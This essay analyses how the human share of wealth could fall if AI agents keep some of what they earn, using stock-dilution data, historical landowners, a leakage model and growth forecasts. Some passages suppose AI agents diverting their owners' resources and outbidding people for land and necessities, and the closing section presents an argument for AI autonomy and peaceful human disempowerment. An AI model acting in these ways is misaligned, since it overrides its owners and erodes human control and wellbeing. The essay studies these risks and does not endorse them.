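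People who buy shares can take expected dilution into account. In the model of Gârleanu and colleagues, the price of the whole market equals the value of the dividends that today's companies will pay, not those of companies yet to be founded. Buyers therefore pay less when they expect many newcomers, and lose only if more arrive than they expected. Shareholders were also paid for taking that risk. The paper attributes about a third of the extra return on US shares over safe assets between 1966 and 2012 to the risk of displacement.

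### Who received the gains

If only the founder's surplus is a real transfer, its size depends on how much of the value of new projects founders keep. *Online Appendix to Winners and Losers* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) estimates that innovators, the model's "inventors", keep 77% of this value, leaving about a quarter for the owners of listed shares.

The estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is 39 percentage points, so a range of one standard error on each side runs from 38% to more than 100%, and a range of two covers everything from none of the value to all of it. Kogan and colleagues had no direct data on the value of private firms, so they inferred the split mainly from average stock returns, by finding the share that made their model best fit those returns.

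When they capped the innovators' part at 60%, or even at 30%, the model still matched the returns about as well, but when they set it to zero, the fit became clearly worse. In the full model, shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets earn 6.3% a year more than expensive ones, which is close to the real figure. With nothing going to innovators, the difference falls to 3.4%. The data therefore support the claim that some value goes to innovators instead of shareholders, but they don't establish whether it is a quarter or three-quarters.

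Some evidence from outside the model suggests that this part is large. When a listed company buys another firm, most of the gain goes to the owners of the firm it buys. Kogan and colleagues also give the example of the British advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. In 1994, its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, asked for a generous pay package, and US fund managers with 30% of the shares voted it down. The Saatchi brothers and several senior executives left and started a rival agency, which soon took some of the old firm's most important clients. The fund managers still had all their shares, but those shares had lost much of their value because of the departures.

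Kogan and colleagues estimate the value of new inventions from how share prices react when companies receive patents. When that value rose, the overall stock market tended to do worse and wealth inequality increased. This fits the idea that inventions move wealth from the owners of existing firms to a small number of winners, but it doesn't measure the size of the transfer.

### Turnover among the very rich

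New names regularly appear among the richest people, as we would expect if founders keep much of the value they create. About a tenth of the people on the Forbes 400, the magazine's list of the richest Americans, drop off every year, according to Zheng (2021). Only 20% of the people on the 1982 list had a family member on the 2018 list.

Many newcomers don't work their way up from the bottom of the list. For each year from 1999 to 2013, Gârleanu and Panageas looked at self-made people who had joined within the previous five years. About 21% of them were in the lowest 50 places, but 23% were already in the top 150. People who had been on the list longer earned ordinary returns. Their fortunes grew about 2% a year more slowly than the S&P 500 with dividends reinvested, a gap that Gârleanu and Panageas interpret as what the rich spent. This gap is unrelated to the 2% dilution rate.

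Gomez (2016), in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, calculated how much of the growth in the richest people's share of wealth comes from newcomers. Suppose the three largest fortunes in a country are 10, 8 and 6, and an entrepreneur's fortune then jumps from 1 to 9. The three largest are now 10, 9 and 8, so their total has risen from 24 to 27, although nobody on the original list has become richer. Gomez calls this "displacement", using the word more broadly than when it is applied to firms.

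From 1983 onwards, two factors of similar size raised the share of US wealth held by the richest 400 people. The wealth of those already on the list grew an average of 1.9% a year faster than the economy, and displacement, in which newcomers overtake people on the list, added 2.3% a year. The published version, *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez 2023), attributes half of the recent rise to displacement.

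On average, the wealth of the existing rich grew faster than the economy, even though new companies diluted the shares they held, because their returns were high and they spent little of them. People's share of wealth can therefore grow despite a 2% dilution rate.

Not all of the turnover came from new firms, either. Fortunes rise and fall by different amounts every year, and that alone makes people overtake each other. If the changes are many and gradual, Gomez shows that

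displacement = (ζ − 1) / 2 × ν²,

where ν measures how much individual fortunes fluctuate in a year and ζ (zeta) is lower when wealth among the rich is more unequal. With ν at about 27% and ζ at about 1.5, the formula gives roughly 2% a year, close to the measured 2.3%.

Gârleanu and Panageas draw the opposite conclusion from their figures. If fortunes changed only gradually, most newcomers should enter near the bottom of the list, and they don't. Both results can be true, since ordinary ups and downs could account for most of the total while a small group of founders enters directly at the top. But a new name on the list isn't necessarily evidence of new capital.

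Displacement in Gomez's figures fell from 3.2% a year in the 1980s to 1.5% in the 2010s. Half of the decline came from smaller fluctuations in individual fortunes, and half came from greater inequality, which widened the gap a newcomer had to cross. Newcomers seem to matter less outside the top 400. *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (Blanchet, 2023) finds that higher saving at the top was the largest cause of the rise in the wealth share of the richest 1% of Americans since the 1980s.

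### The landowners and the Industrial Revolution

The best-known case of old wealth becoming a smaller share of the total is that of the European landowning class. Around 1700, farmland in Britain and France was worth four to five years of national income. All national wealth was worth about six to eight years of income, so farmland made up roughly two-thirds of it. Today farmland is a negligible part of wealth in both countries. Total wealth is again worth about as many years of income as in the eighteenth century, but it now consists mostly of housing, offices, machines and other business assets.

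If farmland's "negligible" fraction of wealth at the end of the three centuries was about 2%, it had fallen by an average of 1.1% a year. Most of this fall was dilution, because new factories, railways and houses added to total wealth, which shrinks farmland's fraction even if its value holds steady. Some was displacement, because cheap grain from newly farmed land overseas reduced what European fields could earn.

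Millidge compares these landowners with people in an AI economy. They owned land and controlled politics, and industry badly needed investment, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become relatively unimportant, even in countries where the change was peaceful. Millidge guesses that existing owners received less than half of the new value then, and that the same is true today.

The guess is not based on data, and the stock-market figures seem to support it only if we ignore the dividends that owners received. In the seven countries without heavy war damage, dividends on existing shares grew by 0.7% a year, about a quarter as fast as the economies, which grew by 3.0%. But owners who reinvested enough of their dividends did not fall behind.

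Several readers of Millidge's essay doubted the example. One said that the heirs of the European nobility are still, on average, rich enough to live without working. Another replied that this counts only the families that stayed rich. Eighteenth-century Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles in a population of 170 to 190 million, or about 2%, and hardly any of their descendants now live off rents from land. A few hundred titled British families with large estates are poor evidence of what happened to the rest. One reader asked for figures on how typical landowners fared, but nobody in the discussion provided any.

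The two sides mostly describe different things. An heir can be far richer than the average person, and richer than any ancestor, while owning a much smaller share of the country's wealth than those ancestors did. Millidge accepts this and thinks many descendants of aristocrats live better than they would have without the Industrial Revolution.

Evidence from Paris suggests that new fortunes diluted old ones late and unevenly. *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy*, by Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal, uses tax records on the estates of people who died between 1807 and 1994. Aristocrats' share of the largest estates grew until 1857, so the new economy seems to have strengthened the old elite for half a century. Large industrial and financial fortunes then overtook aristocratic ones in the decades before the First World War.

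### What else shrank the old fortunes

Dilution was only one cause of the landed families' fall. A family's share of national wealth also shrinks when it spends too much, pays inheritance tax or divides the estate among children. The table shows the size each effect would have under simple assumptions, including 30 years to a generation.

| Cause | Assumption | Average yearly fall | Who ends up with less |
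|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | New capital owned by others adds 2% a year | 2.0% | All existing owners |
| Spending | The family spends 1% of its wealth a year more than it can afford if it is to keep pace | 1.0% | The family |
| Inheritance tax | 40% once a generation | 1.7% | The family |
| Division | Two heirs in each generation | 2.3% | Each heir, but not the family as a whole |

Splitting an estate between two children reduces each heir's share slightly more than a century's typical rate of dilution does. British landowners limited this by leaving most of the land to the eldest son, but that did not protect them from spending or taxes. If a family faced dilution by new capital, division among heirs, spending and taxes together, each heir's share would fall by about 7% a year, with less than a third of that due to new capital.

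Wars and politics greatly reduced old owners' wealth in the twentieth century. Between 1910 and 1950, Britain's national wealth fell steeply relative to its national income. Low saving accounts for about 46% of the fall, lower asset prices, including losses on foreign investments, for about 50%, and physical destruction in the wars for the remaining 4%. In France and Germany, destruction caused about a quarter of the fall. None of these losses required a new class of owners. In some countries, revolutions and land reforms took land from its owners, which is seizure rather than dilution.

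The landowners' decline is therefore good evidence that owning most of today's capital doesn't guarantee owning most of tomorrow's. But any rate of dilution estimated from it would be unreliable, because nobody has separated the effect of new capital from the decline's other causes.

### When the newcomers are not people

In all of these cases, the new owners were people, so the human share of wealth stayed at 100%. The figures measure how quickly owners of existing assets lost share to newcomers, so none is an estimate of the leakage rate λ.

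Human newcomers also become old owners themselves as their fortunes pass to heirs. An industrialist who overtook a duke in 1850 had children, who spent some of the money, divided the rest and paid tax on it. Some married into the duke's family. By 1900 the industrialist's heirs were old money, and others were overtaking them. An AI agent that kept a founder's surplus would have no heirs to divide it and might spend little beyond its running costs. It could still lose its fortune through competition or bad investments, but much of that money might go to other agents. In this respect, the past probably understates how long the dilution would last.

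In another respect, the comparison with landowners overstates the danger, because people can own AI agents, whereas landowners could not own industrialists. If people continue to own all the agents, firms founded by agents would resemble projects on a landowner's own estate, and the landowners' experience would have little relevance.

Political power also worked differently in the past. When British landowners' share of wealth fell, most of the people who gained were fellow citizens, who then voted to tax large estates. Those taxes moved wealth from some people to others. If AI agents became the rich newcomers, similar taxes could move wealth back to people, provided that people still controlled the government.

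It is also unclear whether dilution would speed up in a faster-growing economy. Millidge expects it to, because new sectors would appear more often. The twentieth century is only a weak guide, since most of the 16 countries grew at similar rates. Sweden and Switzerland both grew by 2.5% a year, but dividend growth fell short of that by 0.2 points in Sweden and 2.4 in Switzerland. Dilution that stays at 2% a year and dilution that rises with growth would both fit this record, but the two assumptions lead to very different projections if AI makes the economy grow by 20% or 30% a year.

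## How fast could the human share fall?

If AI agents kept half of the growth on human-held capital, the human share of wealth would halve by the time total wealth had grown fourfold. If they kept a tenth, total wealth would have to grow about a thousandfold first. If total wealth grew 3% a year, the halving would take 47 years in the first case and 234 in the second. At 30% a year, it would take 5 and 26 years. These projections start from the year in which agents can keep what they earn, which no agent is known to do today. They also depend on the leakage rate λ, the share of growth that agents keep, which nobody can measure yet.

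### One per cent of what?

In Millidge's illustration, existing owners lose 1% of value to AI newcomers in each round, so the human share shrinks geometrically towards zero. How quickly it shrinks depends on what the 1% is a percentage of.

If people start out owning all wealth and their share shrinks by 1% of its current value each round, it is 0.99^n after n rounds, which is 90% after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred. The share halves in 69 rounds and falls to 1% in about 458. If a round is a year, the halving takes 69 years, whether the economy is booming or stagnant.

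The human share of wealth could shrink at 1% of the economy's growth rate. If the economy grows by 3% a year, people would then lose about 0.03% of their share each year, and the share would take more than 2,300 years to halve. At 30% growth, it would take about 264 years.

The rest of Millidge's argument fits better with leakage from growth than with leakage from the existing stock. Millidge expects old owners' share of wealth to fall faster when the economy grows faster, because "economic generations" then pass more quickly. If agents took a fixed 1% of the stock every year, the growth rate would not affect how fast that share fell.

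The two versions agree if a round lasts until total wealth has grown by a factor of e (about 2.7). That takes 34 years at 3% growth, close to a human generation, and just under four years at 30%. Sixty-nine such rounds amount to 100 doublings of total wealth. Millidge is therefore right that a 1% leak eventually leaves people with almost nothing, but only after an amount of growth that may be physically impossible. The essay's guess that existing owners get less than half of new value is more worrying, because λ would be above 50% if AI agents received all the rest.

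### From a leak to a share

We can turn λ into a forecast by assuming that all capital earns the same return, nobody spends any of it, and λ never changes. W is total wealth, H is human wealth, and W0 and H0 are their starting values.

1. When total wealth grows by a small fraction dW/W, human-held capital produces growth of H × dW/W.
2. People keep 1 − λ of that growth, so dH = (1 − λ) × H × dW/W. Dividing by H gives dH/H = (1 − λ) dW/W. With a λ of 10%, human wealth grows by 0.9% for every 1% that total wealth grows.
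3. Adding up all these small changes gives log(H/H0) = (1 − λ) log(W/W0), or H/H0 = (W/W0)^(1−λ).
4. People own everything at the start, so H0 = W0. Dividing both sides by W/W0 gives the human share:

h = H/W = (W/W0)^(−λ).

If λ is 50% and total wealth grows fourfold, human wealth doubles and the human share is 4^(−0.5), or one half.

Time does not appear in the formula. Only the amount of growth matters, and the share halves after 1/λ doublings of total wealth.

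| Leakage rate λ | Human share after million-fold growth | Doublings needed to halve the share | Years to halve it at 3% growth | Years to halve it at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 100 | 2,345 | 264 |
| 10% | 25% | 10 | 234 | 26 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2 | 47 | 5 |

Total wealth would take 467 years to grow a million-fold at 3% a year, and 53 years at 30%. If λ is 50%, people would then own a thousandth of all wealth and be a thousand times richer than at the start.

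λ could plausibly be small. In the earlier example, where 5 of every 100 agents that start firms work for themselves, λ was 1.25%. With that value, the human share would take 80 doublings to halve, or about 211 years even at 30% annual growth.

### If the assumptions fail

**A changing λ.** Each doubling of total wealth multiplies the human share by 2^(−λ). The share therefore halves once the λs of successive doublings add up to 1, as they do after ten doublings at 10% or two at 50%. If agents kept half of the growth during an early boom in which wealth doubled twice, and none afterwards, the human share would halve and then stop falling.

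**Unequal returns and spending.** Subtracting the growth of total wealth from the growth of human wealth gives a more general rule:

yearly fall in the human share ≈ λg + (1 − h)x.

The fall is a percentage of the share itself. The yearly growth that human-held capital produces is g, and x is how much faster AI-owned capital grows than human-held capital would without leakage, with both growth rates net of spending.

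With a λ of 10% and growth of 30%, leakage alone reduces the human share by 3% a year. If people also spend 5% of their wealth each year and agents spend nothing, x is 5 percentage points. The share then falls by 3.5% a year while people own 90% of wealth, and by 5.5% a year once they own half. The effect would be the same if agents instead earned 5 points more than people on their investments. While people still own everything, their spending reduces total wealth but leaves their share at 100%.

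Full automation could make it much easier for people to live off their capital without using up all of its returns. Trammell expects interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. A family that spends 3% of its wealth a year uses up its entire return if it earns 3%, but only a tenth of its return if it earns 30%. These returns have to be measured after depreciation, though, and Trammell cites an estimate that AI processors lose 30% of their value each year.

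The term x can also be negative. Suppose λ is 1%, growth is 30%, and human-held capital grows 2 points faster than AI-owned capital, perhaps because agents have high running costs. Leakage reduces the human share by 0.3% a year, and people's faster growth exactly offsets this once agents own 15% of wealth, so the human share stays at 85%. Contrary to what Millidge argues, people can therefore keep a large share without capturing all new value, if their capital grows faster than the agents' capital. With a λ of 10%, the same 2-point advantage would only slow the fall.

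Attitudes to risk could also affect the human share. The Kelly rule sets how much to stake on risky investments to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. According to Trammell, if everybody saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, then under some technical conditions the people who roughly follow this rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. If agents followed it and people invested more cautiously, the human share could approach zero even without leakage.

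In the earlier example of an economy growing by 20% a year, displacement cut growth to 16% and raised λ from 10% to 12.5%. The human share then halves after eight doublings instead of ten. But each doubling takes longer at the lower growth rate, so the share still takes about 37 years to halve, compared with 38 without displacement. Displacement speeds up the fall much more if agents gain what the old firms lose.

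### An upper bound from history

If existing owners' holdings grow at (1 − λ)g while the economy grows at g, they fall behind by λg each year. Dividing the historical gap by the growth rate therefore gives a value for λ. In the seven countries without heavy war damage that Bernstein and Arnott studied, the gap was 2.3 points and growth was 3.0%, so λ was 77%. For the US since 1871, the gap was about 2 points and growth was 3.45%, so λ was about 58%.

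These are upper bounds because they count the whole gap as a gain to newcomers. Buyers paid for much of the new stock, and owners who reinvested enough of their dividends kept pace with the economy. Part of the gap also came from population growth. Using the 1.1-point gap between dividends and output per person lowers the 77% to about 37%. Bernstein and Arnott state that more than half of economic growth comes from new ideas and new enterprises, but this doesn't show that λ is above 50%, since old owners can invest in new enterprises.

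The bound describes the past and may not hold for AI agents, which could capture more than human newcomers did. In the nine war-damaged countries, the same division gives 4.1/2.7, or about 152%. A value above 100% means dividends on existing shares fell while the economy grew. Bernstein and Arnott suggest that very fast technological change might destroy the value of old equipment as wars did. If it did, λ could temporarily exceed 100%.

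The historical figures also don't show whether dilution would speed up with growth. Suppose agents replaced all the newcomers. If they gained a fixed 2% of the market each year, the human share would halve in about 34 years at any growth rate. Suppose they instead gained two-thirds of all growth, which is also 2 points a year when growth is 3%. Halving would then take 35 years at 3% growth but only 4 years at 30%.

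### A separate AI economy

Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy in which both people and AI systems accumulate machines. The human share in that economy could approach zero even if leakage stopped.

The reason is that machines need somebody to direct them. On the human side of the economy, people direct them, perhaps with AI as a tool. The supply of human mental work grows slowly, while AI can expand to use whatever hardware is available. In the long run physical capital grows at the same rate as the mental work that directs it, so the machines on the human side become a shrinking share of the total. In the general rule above, λ could be zero and x would account for the entire fall in the human share.

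Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all capital, and their capital grows by 30% a year while human-held capital grows by 3%. AI then owns half of all capital after about 20 years and 92% after 30. With a leak of 10% in a single economy growing at 30%, the human share takes longer to halve, at 26 years.

But if people could hire AI systems to direct their machines, the human share in this example would stay at 99%. Owners would pay only a little of their income in fees, because physical capital eventually earns nearly all the income. The dual economy therefore seems a poor default forecast unless AI systems refuse to work for people or people refuse to use them.

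Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018) treats humans and machines alike. Both absorb spending to maintain or multiply themselves, and both supply services to the economy. Each group's number in the next period is N′ = G × N, where N is its number now and G is its growth factor, so the group with the higher G becomes a larger part of the total. UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains Korinek's view that superintelligent machines or enhanced humans could command a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence.

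But machines can use resources that people own, and Korinek's growth equation alone can't settle who is entitled to what the machines earn.

Some models rule out leakage by assumption. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that AI replaces all human labour and productivity then grows by 30% a year, but that households own all the AI labour, so the human share stays at 100%. The paper also uses λ, to denote how strongly a household's allocation of AI labour depends on its wealth. When the allocation is proportional to wealth, households compete to save before AI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. If people did save more in advance, they would at least enter the AI economy with more capital.

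### How fast could total wealth grow?

Forecasts of growth under advanced AI differ by a factor of more than ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), which included 69 economists and ended in February 2026. The median economist expected US output to grow about 2.5% a year in 2050. In a scenario where AI could run companies as well as a competent chief executive by 2030, the median rose only to 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. On average, the economists gave that scenario a 14% chance.

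*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares other forecasts. Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI would add only about 0.12 percentage points to annual economic growth over a decade. In a scenario based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth rises steadily from 2.07% in 2026 to 18% in 2045 and then stays there. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade.

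Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why growth might accelerate slowly. Production involves many tasks that depend on each other, so the tasks machines can't do hold back the rest. They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at mental work that now accounts for a third of output, total output would rise by less than 20%. In their simulation based on the history of US business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

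*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the most detailed case for very fast growth. It uses US government data on what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to estimate how fast these industries could expand if robots did all the work. Binder estimates that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. An automated economy could put much more of its output into new factories and robots. Even if it reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months.

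Trammell describes the same mechanism. Extra capital adds less and less as long as people have to use it, just as a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. Once robots can use the hammers and make more robots, capital can grow by reproducing itself. Better technology would then permanently raise the growth rate, because each machine could copy itself sooner.

Binder disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about how long people will remain necessary. The calculation that gives less than 20% holds output on the remaining tasks fixed, so people replaced by machines do no other work. Binder instead moves them to the remaining tasks. If people still have to do one task in 20, moving everyone to that task lets production grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and Binder expects machines to have learned the last tasks by then. Jones and Tonetti's full simulation also lets workers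 move, but machines take over the remaining tasks much more slowly.

The table shows what each growth rate would mean for the human share if total wealth grew at that constant rate.

| Yearly growth | Basis for the growth rate | Years to halve the human share, λ = 10% | Years to halve the human share, λ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median economist, Karger and colleagues | 281 | 56 |
| 3.5% | The same survey, rapid AI progress | 201 | 40 |
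| 9.6% | Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace, rate in 2040 | 76 | 15 |
| 18% | Korinek and Suh scenario, rate from 2045 | 42 | 8 |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 26 | 5 |
| 100% | Binder, physical output | 10 | 2 |

The last row is the least certain, because Binder deliberately counts physical goods rather than their value. If the number of robots doubles while the price of each robot halves, their total value stays the same. Asset prices can also move differently from output. Trammell notes that share prices may fall even as dividends rise, since higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

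The first few doublings would also take longer than the later ones. Binder estimates that if AI capable of all human mental work arrived now, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power plants are expensive and the robot industry would start from almost nothing. If total wealth doubled on the same schedule, a λ of 50% would halve the human share in about six years instead of two. With a λ of 10%, halving it would take eight more doublings at one to two years each, or 14 to 22 years in all.

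### Could growth stop before the share halves?

Some economists in the survey doubted that growth could reach such rates, because power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Binder's model already includes these delays, and it suggests that raw materials would not stop growth either. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would do little harm. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that avoided fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but, in the Forethought interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

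Energy sets a more distant limit. People now use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and solar panels covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times what people use now. If wealth grew in proportion to energy use, 100-fold growth would reduce the human share to 95% if λ is 1%, 63% if λ is 10%, and 10% if λ is 50%.

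With a λ of 50%, the human share would halve after only fourfold growth, long before energy ran short. With a λ of 10%, halving the share would take thousandfold growth, which would require about a tenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Efficiency gains could reduce the energy needed.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) estimates how long energy use could keep growing beyond Earth. People would need the sun's entire output after about 3,000 years of 1% annual growth, or 200 years at 15%. Either way, energy use would be about ten trillion times what it is today. If wealth had grown by as much, the human share would be 74% with a λ of 1% and 5% with a λ of 10%. Even if growth continued to the scale of a galaxy, people would still hold about 61% with a λ of 1%. Halving the human share at that λ would take 100 doublings of wealth, which would require still more energy unless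 efficiency kept improving enormously.

The formula would become less reliable as growth approached such limits, because capital would no longer all earn the same return. Trammell estimates that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources such as land and minerals today. That share may stay low for a long time, but Trammell presumes that it would rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. People's share of wealth could then stop falling or even recover if they still owned most of the land and energy sources, but it could fall further if agents had spent their early profits on land.

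## Does a smaller share matter if people are richer than before?

A smaller share of the world's wealth would not in itself make people poorer. It would matter for things in fixed supply, such as land, because richer buyers can outbid everyone else. It would also matter for influence over companies and governments, which depends partly on how much others can spend. People who own almost no capital have little share to lose, and losing their wages would affect them far more.

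### Ten times richer with a tenth of the total

Suppose people start out owning all wealth, which is worth 100. Total wealth grows a hundredfold to 10,000, and the human share falls to 10%. People now own 1,000, so they are ten times richer. A constant leakage rate of 50% would produce this result.

If robots can make more cars, clothes and medicines whenever demand rises, the prices of these goods need not go up. People can then buy ten times as much as before, and the 9,000 that AI agents own does not reduce that amount.

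If people had kept all the wealth, they would be a hundred times richer than before, assuming the economy had grown just as much without agents that keep their earnings. If it had grown less than tenfold without those agents, people would be poorer with 100% of the wealth than they are with 10%.

Millidge likewise expects people to live in abundance, perhaps with cures for ageing, while they lose power relative to AI.

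### Land and other goods in fixed supply

Suppose a plot of land costs 1 at the start, and all owners, human and AI, keep the same fraction of their wealth in land. The price then rises in step with total wealth, to 100. People's wealth would once have bought 100 plots and now buys 10. They are ten times richer and can afford a tenth as much land. In general,

change in the land people can afford = growth in human wealth / growth in the price of land.

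When the price keeps pace with total wealth, this ratio equals the human share. The table shows other possibilities after the same hundredfold growth.

| Price of land | Land people can afford, compared with the start | When this could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 times as much | Agents want no land, and people need no more than before |
| 10 times higher | The same | Agents want some land, but much less than their wealth could buy |
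| 100 times higher | A tenth | Land stays the same fraction of all wealth |
| 1,000 times higher | A hundredth | Land rises from 5% to 50% of all wealth |

Agents might not want the land that people want. Data centres can stand in deserts, and Growiec and colleagues mention that the AI economy could operate entirely in space. Taller buildings and indoor farms would also let people manage with less land. Farmland's share of total wealth fell during industrialisation. The case in the last row of the table becomes more likely if land and energy eventually limit growth, as Trammell presumes they would.

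People also own the land at the start, and a family that keeps its home doesn't have to buy one at the new price. But if land stayed at 20% of all wealth, it would be worth 2,000 at the end, twice as much as everything people own in the example, so they must have sold or mortgaged at least half of it. If they had kept all of it free of debt, the human share could not have fallen below 20%.

Duvenaud, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto, uses an analogy to explain why owners might sell. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some have loyal human representatives. Companies keep bidding for the forest and the government taxes it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and rent then bankrupts them. Suppose a family owns land worth 1 and shares worth 1, the shares pay 5% a year, and the annual land tax is 1%. The tax takes a fifth of the family's dividends.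 If the land then rises a hundredfold and the shares tenfold, the tax is twice the dividends at the same rates. The family is much richer, but it has to sell assets every year to pay the rest of the tax.

Expensive land could also make necessities expensive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people couldn't afford to live. Suppose a household spends 15% of its income on food, and land makes up a fifth of the cost of food. If land becomes 100 times as expensive and other costs stay the same, food costs about 21 times as much. To buy the same food, a household with ten times its old income would spend 31% of it, while a household whose income had not grown would need about three times its income.

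### What a minority owner can control

Company shares usually carry votes, so people who own a smaller fraction of wealth can have less say in companies. If people owned 10% of every company, AI agents that voted together could choose every board. Changing a UK company's constitution takes at least 75% of the votes, so holders of more than 25% can block a change. With a leakage rate of 50%, people's share would fall to 25% after sixteenfold growth. People could keep more control by holding majorities in a few important companies. Agents with different goals also might not vote together.

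The effect of lobbying also depends on how much others spend. If all owners spent 0.1% of their wealth on it, people's lobbying budget would rise from 0.1 to 1, but agents would spend 9. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and to become wealthier still as a result. They argue for this but don't measure how much a given amount of spending changes policy.

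New capital does not dilute votes in elections, though. Even if people held only a tenth of the wealth, they would still cast every vote unless the law gave votes to AI. According to *How to Count AIs*, people's power to elect representatives and regulate AI is the main protection against the kinds of disempowerment that company law can't prevent. Millidge also expects political power to outlast economic power.

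Owning property is only useful if other people respect the claim. A pensioner could not defend her house against everybody else, but it is normally safe because neighbours, banks and courts all rely on the same rules. Wealthy AI agents would probably want courts to protect their property from other agents, but they would not necessarily need those courts to protect people's property too. Growiec and colleagues warn that a human economy and an AI economy on the same planet could conflict over energy, land and minerals. People's claims would therefore be least secure for the assets that are hardest to replace.

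A commenter on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* thinks military force matters more than wealth. The commenter argues that rulers treated ordinary people badly for most of history, even though they needed their labour, and treated them better only once firearms made mass armies worthwhile. On this view, AI weapons would remove that reason to treat people well. Kulveit replies that one kind of power can partly be converted into another, since a state that doesn't depend on taxing its people can hire mercenaries to control them. Modern armies could already crush much larger uprisings than they do, and Kulveit thinks economic power and culture help to restrain them. If so, a loss of wealth would weaken one of those restraints.

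### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues argue in six steps that people could gradually lose control of their civilisation:

1. People's actions shape economies, states and cultures, which broadly serve human wishes, although nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
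3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others, for example when a rich company changes regulations in its favour and becomes richer.
6. If all the systems drift in this way, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to feed themselves.

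The argument depends mostly on its second step. People earn about 60% of US national income through work, and their spending makes up about 70% of output, so companies have to employ them and sell to them. States have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave governments a reason to educate them and extend their rights. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours.

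This loss of influence could happen even if the human share of wealth stayed at 100%, because it starts with people losing work. Dilution would make it worse by also reducing their influence as investors and customers. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but most economic activity serves purposes that have little to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

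Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everybody would. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. Truthful AI advisers, if these people had them, would warn them that they were about to lose control, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. A gradual process would also give people time to respond. Davidson guesses that if developers had solved technical alignment, everybody could still lose power, but this would be about ten times less likely than a few people gaining extreme power.

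Duvenaud is less confident that good advisers would be enough. Several small states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to make peace, because the diplomats could find cleverer ways to threaten each other. Duvenaud thinks it is an open question whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

Davidson's sketch of AIs that divert their owners' resources to their own ends seems more plausible, because individuals can gain by allowing it. Suppose two people each own 100. The cautious one earns 20% and keeps it all. The other uses less restrained agents, earns 40% and lets them keep a tenth of the gain. After a year, the cautious owner has 120, the other has 136 and the agents have 4, so the human share of total wealth has fallen to 98.5%. In Davidson's sketch, people also adopt beliefs that justify such choices, so the cautious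 owners become a shrinking minority.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it. People who saw it coming could organise, and the expectation of advanced AI might cause a social upheaval before the technology arrived. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect economic pressure to weaken it in politics and culture. Jedlička makes a good case that people would resist, but the historical parallels don't show whether they would succeed. The six steps therefore seem more convincing as a warning for ordinary citizens than as a forecast for those who run states and AI companies.

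### Would a peaceful decline be bad?

One reader of Millidge's essay agreed that people would probably lose most of their relative power, but thought this wouldn't necessarily be bad if AI agents deserve moral concern. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) makes the same case at length and borrows Millidge's comparison with the aristocracy.

Barnett distinguishes violent disempowerment from peaceful disempowerment, in which people lose most of their relative wealth and authority but keep their rights and continue trading with AIs. Disempowerment would not count as peaceful if AIs stole people's wealth or made the planet too hot for humans.

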